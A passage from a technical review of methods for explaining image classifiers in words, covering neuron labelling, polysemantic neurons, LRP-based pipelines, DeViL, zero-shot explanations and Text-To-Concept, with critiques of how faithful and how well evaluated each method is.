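The same problem affected a study of skin lesions, which labelled 64 features of a CLIP model for dermatology, not neurons of a convolutional network. The study scored each label by the correlation, across images, between the label's fit and the feature's activation. Skin images look so alike that the two groups had an average similarity of 0.96, at which full subtraction leaves only 28% of the original length. The full method scored 21.6%, below CLIP-Dissect's 22.9%, while half-strength subtraction scored 25.3%. This result is tentative because the standard errors were more than two points. One example shows why contrast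 could matter in medicine. Several methods labelled a feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The similar images were close-ups too, and the new method chose "longitudinal nail streaks".

### Does a neuron have one meaning?

All these methods look for the best description of a neuron, which makes sense only if the neuron responds to one kind of thing. Bau and colleagues tested a weaker assumption, that single neurons are easier to name than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each neuron with a weighted combination of all 256. Later layers could undo the rotation, so no information was lost, but the number of different labels that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. It is therefore sensible to look for names for individual neurons, though some may have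 several.

Many neurons respond to more than one concept. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons with their formulas and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, such as sports fields, while 31% were *polysemantic*, responding to at least some unrelated things. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found one neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to both hedge mazes and toy terriers. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts share a neuron. Sharing causes little confusion if the concepts rarely appear in the same image.

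To tell a shared neuron from one with a broad meaning, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared which filters in the layer below activate the neuron for different classes. Two breeds of dog should activate it through similar filters. For a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of only 0.47. The researchers then split the neuron's incoming connections between two new neurons. Across all the shared neurons they found in that layer, the first new neuron had on average 114% of the original activation for its own class and −9% for the other.

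Such a neuron, like the one for cat faces and cars in *Zoom In*, has no single label that is always right. Using only the top images makes this worse, because a neuron's weaker responses may have a different meaning. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore divides the activations into ranges and finds a formula for each. LINE can fail similarly because its loop may keep testing labels for one meaning and never reach the other.

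Sparse autoencoders are a more radical response, because they replace neurons as the thing to be named. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one on a small language model. The components are learned directions $d_j$, and a layer's activations $a$ become a weighted sum of them:

$$a\approx\sum_j z_j d_j,\qquad\text{with most } z_j=0$$

There can be many more directions than neurons, so clocks and cauliflowers can each have their own direction. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons and found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered.

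Because these methods only approximate the original network, a description of their components describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods and found that those whose components had cleaner single meanings usually reproduced the original network less exactly. DUNE instead extends the idea of dividing a neuron's incoming connections. It groups the neuron's strongest activations by which units in the layer below caused them, without using class labels, and gives each group its own subunit. If a neuron has a weight of 2 from a filter for clock digits and 3 from a filter for florets, one subunit gets the 2 and the other gets the 3. The subunits always add up to the neuron's original value before the ReLU, so the classifier's predictions do not change. An explanation could then name the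 subunit that was active in a particular photograph, instead of using one label for the whole neuron.

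## Assembling an explanation from labelled parts: two pipelines

Two pipelines, from 2018 and 2024, first select the evidence for a prediction, then find words for it, and finally write the sentence. Neither trains a sentence generator on captions or explanations of the classes. They differ mainly in the source of their words, which is a separate network in the 2018 pipeline and labels for the classifier's own neurons in the 2024 one.

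### A robot that explains which floor it is on

In *Classifier Labels as Language Grounding for Explanations*, Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018) wanted a service robot to explain how it identified which floor of a building it was on. A moving robot can't always show people a heatmap, and the floors, unlike birds, had no written descriptions to learn from. The robot takes a photograph outside the lift, and a convolutional classifier assigns the photograph to one of six floors.

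To explain the result, the program computes the gradient of the class probability with respect to every pixel, smooths it, and marks the half of the pixels with the highest values as important. YOLO9000, a ready-made network, then draws boxes around the objects in the photograph and names them. The program keeps a box if enough of it is marked as important and its label is not on a list of rejected words. It notes which cell of a 3-by-3 grid contains the centre of the box. Finally, it keeps only objects that it also found in five example images of that floor, and fills in a template: "I am in floor 3, because I see pot at left top", and so on.

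This method requires access to the classifier's gradients, a detector that can recognise the objects in the building, a few images of each floor, and someone to write the list of rejected words. YOLO9000 receives only the photograph, not the floor classifier's feature maps. The word "chair" therefore means only that YOLO9000 recognised a chair in a region to which the floor classifier was sensitive, and the classifier may have responded to the carpet between the chair's legs.

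Some of the labels were wrong. YOLO9000 called some walls "electric refrigerator", so Selvaraj and colleagues added that label to the exclusion list. This removes the wrong word but doesn't supply "wall", and a wall may be what identifies a floor. Two test images of floor 7 showed little more than a brown wall, and the detector found no objects in them.

The test for importance is also loose. With half of all pixels marked, a randomly placed box would be half covered on average. The paper gives the required overlap as 0.5 in one place, which roughly half of random boxes would pass, and as 0.5% in another, which nearly all would pass.

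The comparison with example images makes the explanations more typical of the floor, which is not always better. Selvaraj and colleagues argue that a plant should not be given as a reason for recognising a hallway if plants are uncommon there. But if the plant raised the score, it was part of the reason, and an unusual object is a likely cause of a mistake. They also tried naming only objects that set a floor apart from the others, but the floors have similar furniture, so there was often nothing to name. They evaluated the explanations through examples and did not check whether removing a named object would change the prediction.

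*TbExplain* (Aminimehr, Khani and colleagues, 2023), a later system for scene classifiers, has much the same design. It combines a newer version of YOLO with heatmaps from Grad-CAM or LIME, which estimates importance by hiding parts of the image. It multiplies the share of an object's box that the heatmap covers by the detector's confidence, and names the object if the product exceeds 0.08. An object detected with 90% confidence therefore needs only about 9% of its box covered.

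For each of 108 images, the researchers listed up to three objects that best represented the scene, such as a bed for a bedroom, and reported that TbExplain's explanations were 65.94% accurate against these lists. The lists record what people find typical of a scene, so this figure measures the plausibility of the explanations, although the researchers take it as evidence that TbExplain interprets the classifier's reasoning correctly.

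When the classifier's confidence is low, TbExplain replaces the prediction with one based on how often the detected objects occur in each kind of scene. The explanatory sentence then lists those objects, which in these cases are the basis for the label, but the label no longer comes from the classifier.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The 2024 pipeline of Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek selects neurons instead of pixels. It uses *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced as a way to divide a class score among the parts of a network. LRP starts with the score, divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, and so on. The shares in every layer must add up to the original score.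 The basic rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hj}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the relevance of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its activation, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

In the toy classifier, the two maps contribute 2 and −1 to the class score of 1, so these are also their relevances. All the relevance of the first map belongs to its top right corner, its only nonzero position. If that activation came from two inputs that contributed 3 and 1, they would receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5.

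LRP gives no relevance to a feature map that is zero everywhere, so it would not select a filter for red crowns when the crown is out of view, whereas FLEX can. For the last feature maps of a classifier with average pooling, LRP's relevance is the product of activation and weight that Guo and Farrell used. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved more generally in *Not Just A Black Box* that, in a network with ReLUs, LRP's basic rule gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the gradient, provided the calculation includes the constant terms.

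This puts LRP closer to Grad-CAM than Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest. They rule out Grad-CAM because it scores pixels and their pipeline needs scores for neurons. But Grad-CAM computes a weight for each map before it adds the maps together. In the toy classifier, multiplying that weight by the sum of the map's activations gives the same values as the LRP relevances, 0.5 × 4 = 2 and −0.25 × 4 = −1.

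LRP is also a family of methods more than a single formula, because Bach and colleagues define it by constraints that several rules satisfy. One of their example rules preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the score, so no feature could count against a class. They consider this unrealistic for many problems.

The original rule covers only consecutive layers, but ResNets also have *skip connections*, which carry activations past some layers and add them back in later. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) proposes two ways to divide the relevance where the paths meet, either equally or according to what each path contributed. The choice can change which neurons rank highest in earlier layers, but it doesn't affect the ranking of the maps that go straight into the final pooling.

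### From ten neurons to "lakeside"

The pipeline takes the ten neurons with the highest relevance and looks up a MILAN label for each, a phrase generated from the images that most activate the neuron. To find where each neuron responds in the current photograph, it maps the areas where the activation exceeds half its maximum and divides the map into a 3-by-3 grid. Fixed rules merge the cells into phrases such as "lower half", which refers to the two lower rows even though they cover two-thirds of the image.

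The result is a structured record with the predicted class and ten entries. GPT-4 turns it into text, guided by instructions and one worked example. The example's class is "lakeside", and its ten labels include "nature", "the ocean", "grass", "the color green", "animal heads" and "dogs and guinea pig". Nature and the ocean both have the positions left, right and bottom. The sample answer printed in the paper combines them into one clause and gives the positions only once. It then mentions grass and the colour green, but not the animals.

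The instructions tell GPT-4 to leave out any label that does not fit the class and never to mention the omission. It may keep labels with an indirect connection, such as "fountain" for the class "sea", because both involve water.

For one photograph that the classifier labelled "lakeside", GPT-4 wrote that the model had detected water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom left, and "items with straight features". The word "volcanoes" comes from other images that strongly activate one of the classifier's neurons, which was also active in the upper part of this photograph. The word can therefore be faithful to the classifier even if the scene contains no volcano. In the robot's explanation, by contrast, "chair" is YOLO9000's label for something in the photograph itself.

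### Ratings, covering and masking

Wojciechowski and colleagues tested the pipeline on a ResNet-18 that classified only 41.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. ResNet-18s usually reach about 70%. They note that high accuracy was not their goal, but a weak classifier's predictions may be easier to change, so the percentages below might not hold for a stronger one.

They compared the pipeline with Show, Attend and Tell, an image captioner, and NLX-GPT, which answers questions about images and explains its answers.

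| Measure | Pipeline | NLX-GPT | Show, Attend and Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.00 | 2.21 | 2.03 |
| Convincing (1–5) | 3.07 | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.71 | 3.65 | 4.32 |
| Prediction changed after covering the named regions | 88% | 60% | 50% |
| Prediction changed with only the named regions visible (lower is better) | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Prediction changed after masking the chosen neurons | 66% | 19% | 20% |

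Five of the ten raters were researchers who had published on explainable AI, and they gave the pipeline 3.46 for overall quality. The other five were non-experts, for whom such explanations are mainly intended, and they gave it 2.54, below the middle of the scale. The baselines were also easy to beat in some cases. For example, NLX-GPT explained why an image showed a bathroom when the classifier had labelled it "cradle".

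In the covering test, people read an explanation and placed white rectangles over the parts of the image it mentioned, up to half the total area. The probability of the predicted class fell by 0.46 on average with the pipeline's explanations, compared with 0.30 and 0.26 for the baselines. This suggests that the pipeline names regions that matter more to the classifier. However, its explanations are longer and list many positions, so people may simply have covered more of the image. A comparison with randomly placed rectangles of the same size would have helped rule this out. In the reverse test, people left only the named regions visible, and the prediction changed in 66% of cases, so those regions were usually not enough to produce the original prediction.

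In the masking test, people read an explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN labels, and the researchers switched those neurons off. The predicted class lost 0.34 of its probability on average with the pipeline, and 0.07 or less with the baselines. The pipeline's readers had an advantage, however, because their explanations were written from the same labels as the list. With the baselines, nearly all of the effect came from the first neuron, which Wojciechowski and colleagues attribute to classes with one obvious feature, such as water for "sea". With the pipeline, the effect kept growing as the researchers masked more neurons.

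The explanations are less specific than these results might suggest. The phrase "straight features" appears in four of the six examples printed in the paper, those for a lakeside, a cradle, a volcano and a library. An "indent in an hourglass shape" appears in the explanations for both the cradle and a wall clock. In a test on 500 images, explanations for different classes had a BLEU score of 26 against one another. Strong noise changed 81% of the predictions, yet explanations of the same image before and after the noise scored only slightly higher, at 31.

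### Errors at each stage

Wojciechowski and colleagues state that their explanations are not completely faithful. The explanations depend on LRP to find the right neurons and on MILAN to describe them, and both "still occasionally produce incorrect results". The researchers therefore advise caution, and add that language models can reproduce social biases from their training data.

MILAN's labels seem to be wrong more often than "occasionally". *CoSy* tested them with generated pictures, much as the later LINE study did. For 50 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.61 for MILAN and 0.93 for CLIP-Dissect, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the gap may come from abstract labels such as "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into a picture. But Oikarinen and Weng also found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate and often too generic or wrong, and *Natural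 Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the paper that introduced MILAN, describes them as "partial" and potentially "noisy". A better labelling method could replace MILAN without any other change to the pipeline.

Even if every label is right, the explanation can mislead because it uses only ten of the 512 neurons in the network's last convolutional layer. Choosing the ten with the highest scores also leaves out any neuron that counted against the class. The positions are vague too, since a "lower half" that covers two-thirds of the image may include much that the neuron did not respond to.

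For the last stage, non-experts compared the records with GPT-4's texts. They found unsupported content in 8% of the texts and omissions in 44%, and considered 58% acceptable overall. For Llama 3 70B, an open model, the figures were 46%, 64% and 58%. Wojciechowski and colleagues expected omissions because they had asked for a summary.

Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes here, but they would still follow the instruction to drop labels that do not fit. Suppose the classifier had learned to recognise lakes partly by the dogs that people photograph there. The record would contain "dogs", but the text would leave it out. This is the same problem as the robot's with the unusual plant. Both pipelines filter out the evidence most useful for finding a fault.

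GPT-4 can also make a poor match between a label and a class sound reasonable. In the explanation for a volcano, it wrote that the model had identified "a gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava". The gusher presumably comes from a neuron's label, but GPT-4 seems to have added the lava to connect that label to the class.

In *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025), a variant of LRP picks five filters of a VGG-16, and GPT-4o labels each one from six example images. In a separate step, GPT-4o receives the photograph, the predicted class and a heatmap for each filter, and classifies how the label relates to the highlighted region and to the class. It can answer "misassociation" if the concept is unrelated to the class, which may indicate a problem in the classifier.

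GPT-4o can still explain away a label that doesn't seem to fit the prediction. One filter that contributed to the prediction "cheeseburger" had a label about wooden sticks. GPT-4o wrote that the highlighted French fries look like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. This explanation is a guess based on the photograph and general knowledge, though it may well be right.

The percentages in these texts also need careful reading. The explanation for an American chameleon gives 40.62% for "lizards" and 21.29% for green leaves or stems. Its five percentages add up to 100, so they seem to be shares among the five selected filters and to exclude the rest of the layer.

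In a questionnaire with 21 volunteers and eight images, 78% of answers agreed that a label fitted the filter's example images, but 61% agreed that the description identified the highlighted areas in the photograph. For the most relevant filter, 92% found the explanation useful, compared with 56% to 58% for the other four. Kůr and colleagues did not test whether switching off the five filters would change the prediction.

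## Turning a feature vector into a sentence: DeViL and zero-shot explanations

In the pipelines, the language model receives labels instead of the classifier's own numbers. Two other methods skip the labels and add a network between the classifier and a ready-made language model, so that the image's features influence which words come out. Both leave the classifier and the language model unchanged. *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) trains the added network on about three million captioned images. *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) trains it without captions, using only the names of the classifier's classes. "Zero-shot" here means that the method has no example explanations to learn from.

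### DeViL: a translator trained on captions

A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, so another network can supply such lists directly, even if they don't correspond to actual words. DeViL trains a transformer, the *translation network*, to turn image features into ten of these lists. The language model, usually the small OPT-125M, then generates text from them as it would from a written prompt.

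The captions come from CC3M, a collection of images and texts from the web. For each caption, the translation network learns to increase

$$\sum_k\log p_{LM}(t_k\mid \hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_{10},\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Here $t_k$ is the caption's $k$th token, the $\hat p$ are the ten lists, and $p_{LM}$ is the probability the language model assigns to the token. Training changes only the translation network's weights and takes 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

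Dani and colleagues want to describe what one layer encodes at one place in an image, but captions describe whole images. During training, their program averages each layer's feature maps over all positions to get one vector per layer, then passes the vectors for several layers to the translation network together. When the network later describes one place in a photograph, it receives only the vector at a single position in a single layer. It would normally handle this input badly because its training included nothing similar.

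The solution is dropout, which randomly leaves out parts of the input during training. DeViL drops each layer with a probability of one half, and does the same to each position before the averaging. For a ResNet-50, it uses three layers and draws again if all three are dropped, so the translation network receives a single layer in three cases out of seven. The network almost never receives a single position, because the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 measure 7 by 7 and the average usually covers about 25 of the 49 positions. Describing one position therefore still goes beyond what the network was trained on.

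Dani and colleagues measured how dropout affects captions produced from only the last layer of CLIP's image transformer. The CIDEr score was 4.7 without dropout, 73.7 with layer dropout and 75.9 with both kinds, so layer dropout is clearly essential. But these captions describe whole images, so the scores are only weak evidence about single positions.

The researchers also took the description of the centre position of an image and used CLIP to find which of four crops around the centre matched it best. Descriptions from an early layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 most often matched the crop of 64 by 64 pixels, while those from the last layer most often matched the full image of 224 by 224. This makes sense because later layers combine information from larger areas, but it means that a last-layer description of one position may describe the whole scene.

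### Heatmaps for any word

DeViL can also show where a layer encodes a particular word. The program passes the features from each position to the translation network separately and records the probability that the language model gives to the word:

$$H_{ij}(\text{word})=p_{LM}\big(\text{word}\mid f(g_{ij})\big)$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the numbers at row $i$ and column $j$ of one layer's maps, and $f$ is the translation network. If "pizza" has a probability of 0.2 at the bottom left and 0.001 elsewhere, the heatmap is bright only at the bottom left. The word doesn't have to be one of the classifier's classes.

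As one might expect, later layers tend to give more specific descriptions. For the same spot in a photograph, the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 gave "pizza on a wooden table", while a lower layer gave "a plate of food at the table". In CLIP's ResNet-50, a zebra produced a strong response to "zebra" in the last layer, "animal" in a middle layer and "pattern" in an early one. Descriptions from the early layer also used fewer different words, 3,374 compared with 5,228 for the last layer.

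DeViL's heatmaps show where the features make a word likely, whereas Grad-CAM's show what raised a class score. Dani and colleagues compared the two by removing the brightest pixels in each heatmap from the image first and tracking the classifier's probability for its class. At the last layer, the deletion score was 0.466 for DeViL and 0.342 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. When they instead added the brightest pixels first, the scores were 0.697 and 0.763, where higher is better. DeViL scored better in only one of six comparisons, the insertion test at the earliest layer. They point out that Grad-CAM has access to gradients and specialises in the classifier's own classes.

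DeViL doesn't use gradients or the final-layer weights, so scrambling those weights would change the classifier's predictions but not DeViL's sentences.

### Captions and neuron descriptions

DeViL scored well at captioning for its size, and its score depended heavily on the network that supplied the features. On CC3M, its CIDEr score was 65.7 with the ImageNet ResNet-50, 78.4 with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 86.3 with CLIP's transformer. ClipCap, an earlier captioner with a similar design, scored 71.8 with CLIP features. Part of DeViL's lead came from its language model, as DeViL scored 76.6 when both systems used GPT-2.

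Dani and colleagues also trained DeViL on the human descriptions of neurons collected for MILAN. For each neuron, DeViL averaged the features of the 15 masked images that activate the neuron most. Over 13 tests, most of which involved kinds of network or training data not covered by the training examples, DeViL had an average BERTScore of 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN.

This improvement may not come from what is distinctive about DeViL, since ClipCap, which has no dropout over layers, reached 0.381. DeViL had a clearer lead over ClipCap on CIDEr, with 33.7 to 25.1. The image features in this test also came from CLIP's ResNet-50, not from the networks whose neurons DeViL described. The test shows that DeViL can summarise what 15 image regions have in common, as MILAN does, but not that it can translate a classifier's own features faithfully.

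### Using class names instead of captions

Sammani and Deligiannis start from the weights in the classifier's final layer. A program that could compute such weights for the phrase "a freshwater fish" could score a photograph against that phrase as if the phrase were another class.

An ImageNet classifier provides 1,000 examples of how to do this, because each class has a name and a list of weights. For every class, a frozen text encoder called MPNet converts a phrase such as "an image of a tench" into numbers. A small network with two layers, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then maps these numbers to a predicted weight vector $\hat w_c$. Training makes the predicted vector point in the same direction as the real one, $w_c$:

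$$L=\sum_{c}\left(1-\frac{\hat w_c\cdot w_c}{\lVert\hat w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Training takes about ten seconds. MPNet was trained only on text, and Sammani and Deligiannis avoid CLIP's text encoder here because CLIP was also trained on images.

A thousand names can be enough because the MLP doesn't have to learn what words mean. MPNet already places names with similar meanings close together, and the classifier's weight vectors are arranged in a similar way. In a ResNet-50, the vectors for sharks and rays form one cluster and those for small birds form another. The MLP only has to map one arrangement onto the other. MPNet may not recognise "tench", for example, but the weights for tench are close to those for goldfish, so the MLP can learn that the unfamiliar name belongs with the fish.

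Still, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights per class, and many different mappings would fit 1,000 examples. Sammani and Deligiannis therefore use two techniques that make the most of each example:

- *Input dropout* sometimes sets half of the numbers from MPNet to zero. One class name then produces many slightly different inputs with the same target, so phrases near the name also map to the neighbourhood of that class.
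- *Learned soft dropout* multiplies each number in the MLP's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the text. Despite the name, nothing about it is random.

To measure the effect, they trained the MLP on 900 class names and let it predict weights for the other 100. In the *generalised* setting, the classifier then has to choose among all 1,000 classes, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. For photographs of the 100 unseen classes, a ResNet-50 achieved:

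| Training of the MLP | Accuracy on unseen classes |
|---|---|
| Squared error as the loss | 3.12% |
| Cosine loss | 5.86% |
| With input dropout | 17.24% |
| With learned soft dropout as well | 33.28% |

Input dropout added 11.38 percentage points and soft dropout another 16.04. The best earlier method, ICIS, reached 13.04%.

When the classifier chooses only among the 100 unseen classes, however, the new method was right for 50.88% of photographs and ICIS for 49.80%. ICIS seems to predict weights for new names about as well as the new method does, but its classifier tends to choose familiar classes over new ones when both are available. ICIS was more accurate on the 900 familiar classes, with 74.18% to 66.77%. An explanation compares new phrases with one another, so the nearly equal figures are arguably more relevant.

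The quality of the mapping also depends on the classifier. For a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, accuracy on unseen classes in the generalised setting was only 11.66%. Soft dropout did not help with every classifier, and Sammani and Deligiannis left it out for 18 of their 38.

### Searching for the next word

Once the MLP can place any text among the classifier's features, the remaining task is to find a sentence that fits a given feature vector. For this, the researchers train the MLP on all 1,000 names and use the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. They attach a *prefix* to GPT-2, which consists of five adjustable lists of numbers in each attention block that influence every word the model produces.

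Suppose the sentence so far is "this is a". GPT-2 supplies its 512 most likely next tokens, which might include "cat", "jacket" and "water". The program adds each one separately to the sentence, converts the result with MPNet and the MLP, and measures its cosine similarity to the image's feature vector. A softmax turns the 512 similarities into target probabilities. The program then adjusts the prefix to move GPT-2's probabilities towards the targets, and takes the token that is now most likely. A second term in the loss keeps GPT-2 close to its usual predictions, because the text could otherwise become ungrammatical.

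This continues for up to 20 tokens. After 20 rounds, the program has 20 sentences and picks the one with the best CLIP-Score. One explanation takes about 35 seconds and may require comparing more than 200,000 pieces of text with the feature vector.

At each point in the sentence, the search can choose only from the 512 words to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability, however well another word matches the features.

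### Results for a ResNet-50

Sammani and Deligiannis tested the sentences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared them with sentences from versions of NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, two models trained on 141,000 written explanations from a dataset introduced in *Uni-NLX* (2023). CLIP-Score measures how well a sentence fits the photograph. To measure feature similarity, the researchers generated a picture from each sentence and compared the ResNet-50's features for that picture with its features for the original photograph.

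| Measure | Zero-shot method | Supervised models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Score (higher is better) | 30.56 | 28.38–28.53 |
| Feature similarity (higher is better) | 0.708 | 0.703–0.710 |

A two-point lead is not trivial on this scale. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found that random phrases about the predicted class and phrases chosen to match the photograph differed by only about one point. But CLIP-Score doesn't involve the classifier, and the zero-shot method has an advantage because it uses the same score to choose its final sentence.

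The feature similarity does involve the classifier, but the methods scored practically the same on it, which weakens the claim that the zero-shot sentences are more faithful. The supervised models had the same CLIP-Scores for every classifier in the comparison, which suggests that they produced the same sentences each time, without using the ResNet-50's features. If sentences produced this way score 0.71, that score is not evidence that a sentence describes what the ResNet-50 encoded. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, the zero-shot sentences scored 0.364, while the supervised ones scored 0.443 to 0.458.

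### A turtle, a volcano and glowing jellyfish

The examples are more convincing. The ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a leatherback turtle as a volcano, and Grad-CAM could only show that it had focused on the main object. The zero-shot sentence explained the prediction as "fire burning on the volcano lava flows, a bright red glow erupts". Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the red light misled the classifier and that the classifier is not robust to changes in colour.

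That suggestion is useful and would be easy to test by correcting the colour of the photograph, though the paper doesn't report such a test. The phrase "bright red glow" could help someone find the fault, but "lava" and "erupts" often accompany "volcano" in any text, so they may come from GPT-2 or MPNet.

For a photograph of a jellyfish, the explanation was "jellyfish glow in a tube on the screen". Sammani and Deligiannis call the tube and the screen contextual errors, but they consider the glow revealing. They found that most of ImageNet's training photographs of jellyfish show glowing ones, so the classifier may have learned to rely on the glow.

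Other sentences make sense only if one reads them generously. In one, a tree frog has "its head covered by a green lizard on top", which Sammani and Deligiannis interpret as a green, lizard-like head. They argue that such sentences still help people understand the classifier. But a reader who has to decide which part of a sentence is wrong will probably keep the part that sounds reasonable, which makes the explanation more plausible but not more faithful.

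They also acknowledge that the method sometimes describes general features of an image instead of specific ones. For a pill bottle with jars in the background, its description included caffeine and garlic powder. The same tendency helps the method caption everyday photographs. Using ResNet-50 features, it scored 14.9 on CIDEr, compared with 14.6 and 12.8 for two earlier captioners that also needed no training on captions.

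### Do captions count as explanations?

Sammani and Deligiannis criticise methods that train on people's sentences because the results reflect their writers' reasoning. They consider this especially evident in DeViL, which they say treats image captions as explanations. Isabel Rio-Torto, a joint first author of DeViL, later took a similar view as first author of *WeNLEX*, which describes the results of training on human explanations as plausible but not faithful. *WeNLEX* credits Sammani and Deligiannis with the first zero-shot attempt to solve the problem.

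DeViL's translation network learns from captions how to put features into words, but the features still come from the network under study. Dani and colleagues show this with a photograph that contains the written word "pizza". The heatmap for "pizza" highlights the writing when the features come from CLIP, which was trained on images and text, but not when they come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The photograph and the caption collection are the same in both cases, so the heatmaps should not differ in this way if DeViL merely repeated what people say about such pictures.

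The reply works less well for complete sentences. For one position in a photograph, DeViL produced "this is a candle that i have been using for a while". No image feature could encode how long someone has used a candle, so this detail must come from the captions' style or from the language model. DeViL described a zebra as a "biological species of a black and white striped", probably because CC3M replaces many specific names with general terms.

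DeViL can also miss information that a network has encoded. CLIP's ResNet-50 gave one dog a 44% probability of being an American Staffordshire Terrier, the correct breed, but DeViL couldn't identify the breed from the network's features. Dani and colleagues suspect that the breed's name is too rare in the CC3M captions used to train DeViL.

### Biases from names and from language

Replacing captions with class names removes one source of bias but introduces another. ImageNet has a class called "jellyfish" but none called "glow", so the MLP has to place "glow" among the classifier's features using only the word relationships that MPNet learned from text. If people often write about glowing jellyfish, MPNet may place the two words close together, and the MLP may then map "glow" to somewhere near the jellyfish weights. In that case "glow" would match almost any photograph that the classifier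 recognises as a jellyfish, even if the classifier doesn't rely on the glow.

Checking the training photographs cannot rule this out, since people write about glowing jellyfish for the same reason they photograph them. A better test would be whether "glow" still scores highly for jellyfish in daylight. The researchers' own failures suggest the concern is real. They attribute "caffeine" and "garlic" to the closeness of these words to "jars", and an obscene explanation for a crane to a slang word that can also mean a bird.

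The mapping can produce odd results even without GPT-2. In a variant called *concept discovery*, it ranks phrases from a concept bank written by a language model. For a photograph of a tench, the ResNet-50's top five phrases included "a freshwater fish", but also "brass or bronze", "metal or plastic" and one about wire mesh. "Brass or bronze" might reflect the fish's colour, but it could equally be an error in the mapping. Adding the top phrases to the class names raised the accuracy of the predicted weights from 63.42% to 73.66%, which Sammani and Deligiannis take as evidence of faithfulness. However, the program chose these phrases for their similarity to the image's features, so they would tend to bring the weights closer to those features even if the prediction didn't depend on the concepts the phrases describe.

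A classifier with fewer classes would give the MLP less to learn from. *WeNLEX* questions whether training would work at all in that case, and notes that the method cannot handle images with several correct labels. A bird classifier trained on CUB, for example, has only 200 class names, all for birds, which would give the MLP little guidance on where to place "water" or "branch". Someone would need those words to find out whether the classifier relies on the background.

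Both methods also describe the image's features as a whole, regardless of which features raised the class score. Neither captions nor class names can fix this limitation. Yamauchi and colleagues object that such methods describe what is visible instead of what led to the prediction.

In the toy classifier, for example, the feature vector is (1, 1) and the weights for "cardinal" are 2 and −1, so the second feature counts against the prediction. Suppose the MLP maps "a red crest" to (3, 0) and "a snowy branch" to (0, 3). Both phrases have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the feature vector, so the search would rank them equally. If the program first multiplied each feature by its weight for "cardinal", the vector would be (2, −1), with similarities of 0.89 for the crest and −0.45 for the branch.

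## Choosing phrases by their effect on the prediction: Text-To-Concept, TEXTER and FaithTrace

Text-To-Concept, TEXTER and FaithTrace progress from describing the whole feature vector to finding phrases that affect the class score. All three pick short phrases from a concept bank instead of writing sentences, and use the same kind of map from the classifier's features to CLIP. Text-To-Concept picks the phrases that best match the photograph. TEXTER picks those that best match a synthetic image of the features that mattered most, and FaithTrace picks those that would raise the class score fastest.

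### A linear map from the classifier to CLIP

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connected ordinary classifiers to language through CLIP's shared space for images and texts. They ran the same photographs through a classifier and through CLIP's image encoder, and fitted a map that predicts CLIP's numbers from the classifier's feature vector. The fitting minimises the average squared error:

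$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\lVert W F(x)+b-E(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $F(x)$ is the feature vector for photograph $x$, $E(x)$ is the vector that CLIP produces for it, and $N$ is the number of photographs. Only the weights $W$ and constants $b$ change during training. The photographs come from ImageNet's training set and need no captions. In experiments with different amounts of data, a random fifth of the set was roughly enough.

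To score a phrase such as "red food", the program inserts it into templates like "a bad photo of the …" and "art of the …", and averages the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for them. It then computes the cosine similarity between this average and the mapped features of the photograph. The phrases with the highest similarity become the explanation.

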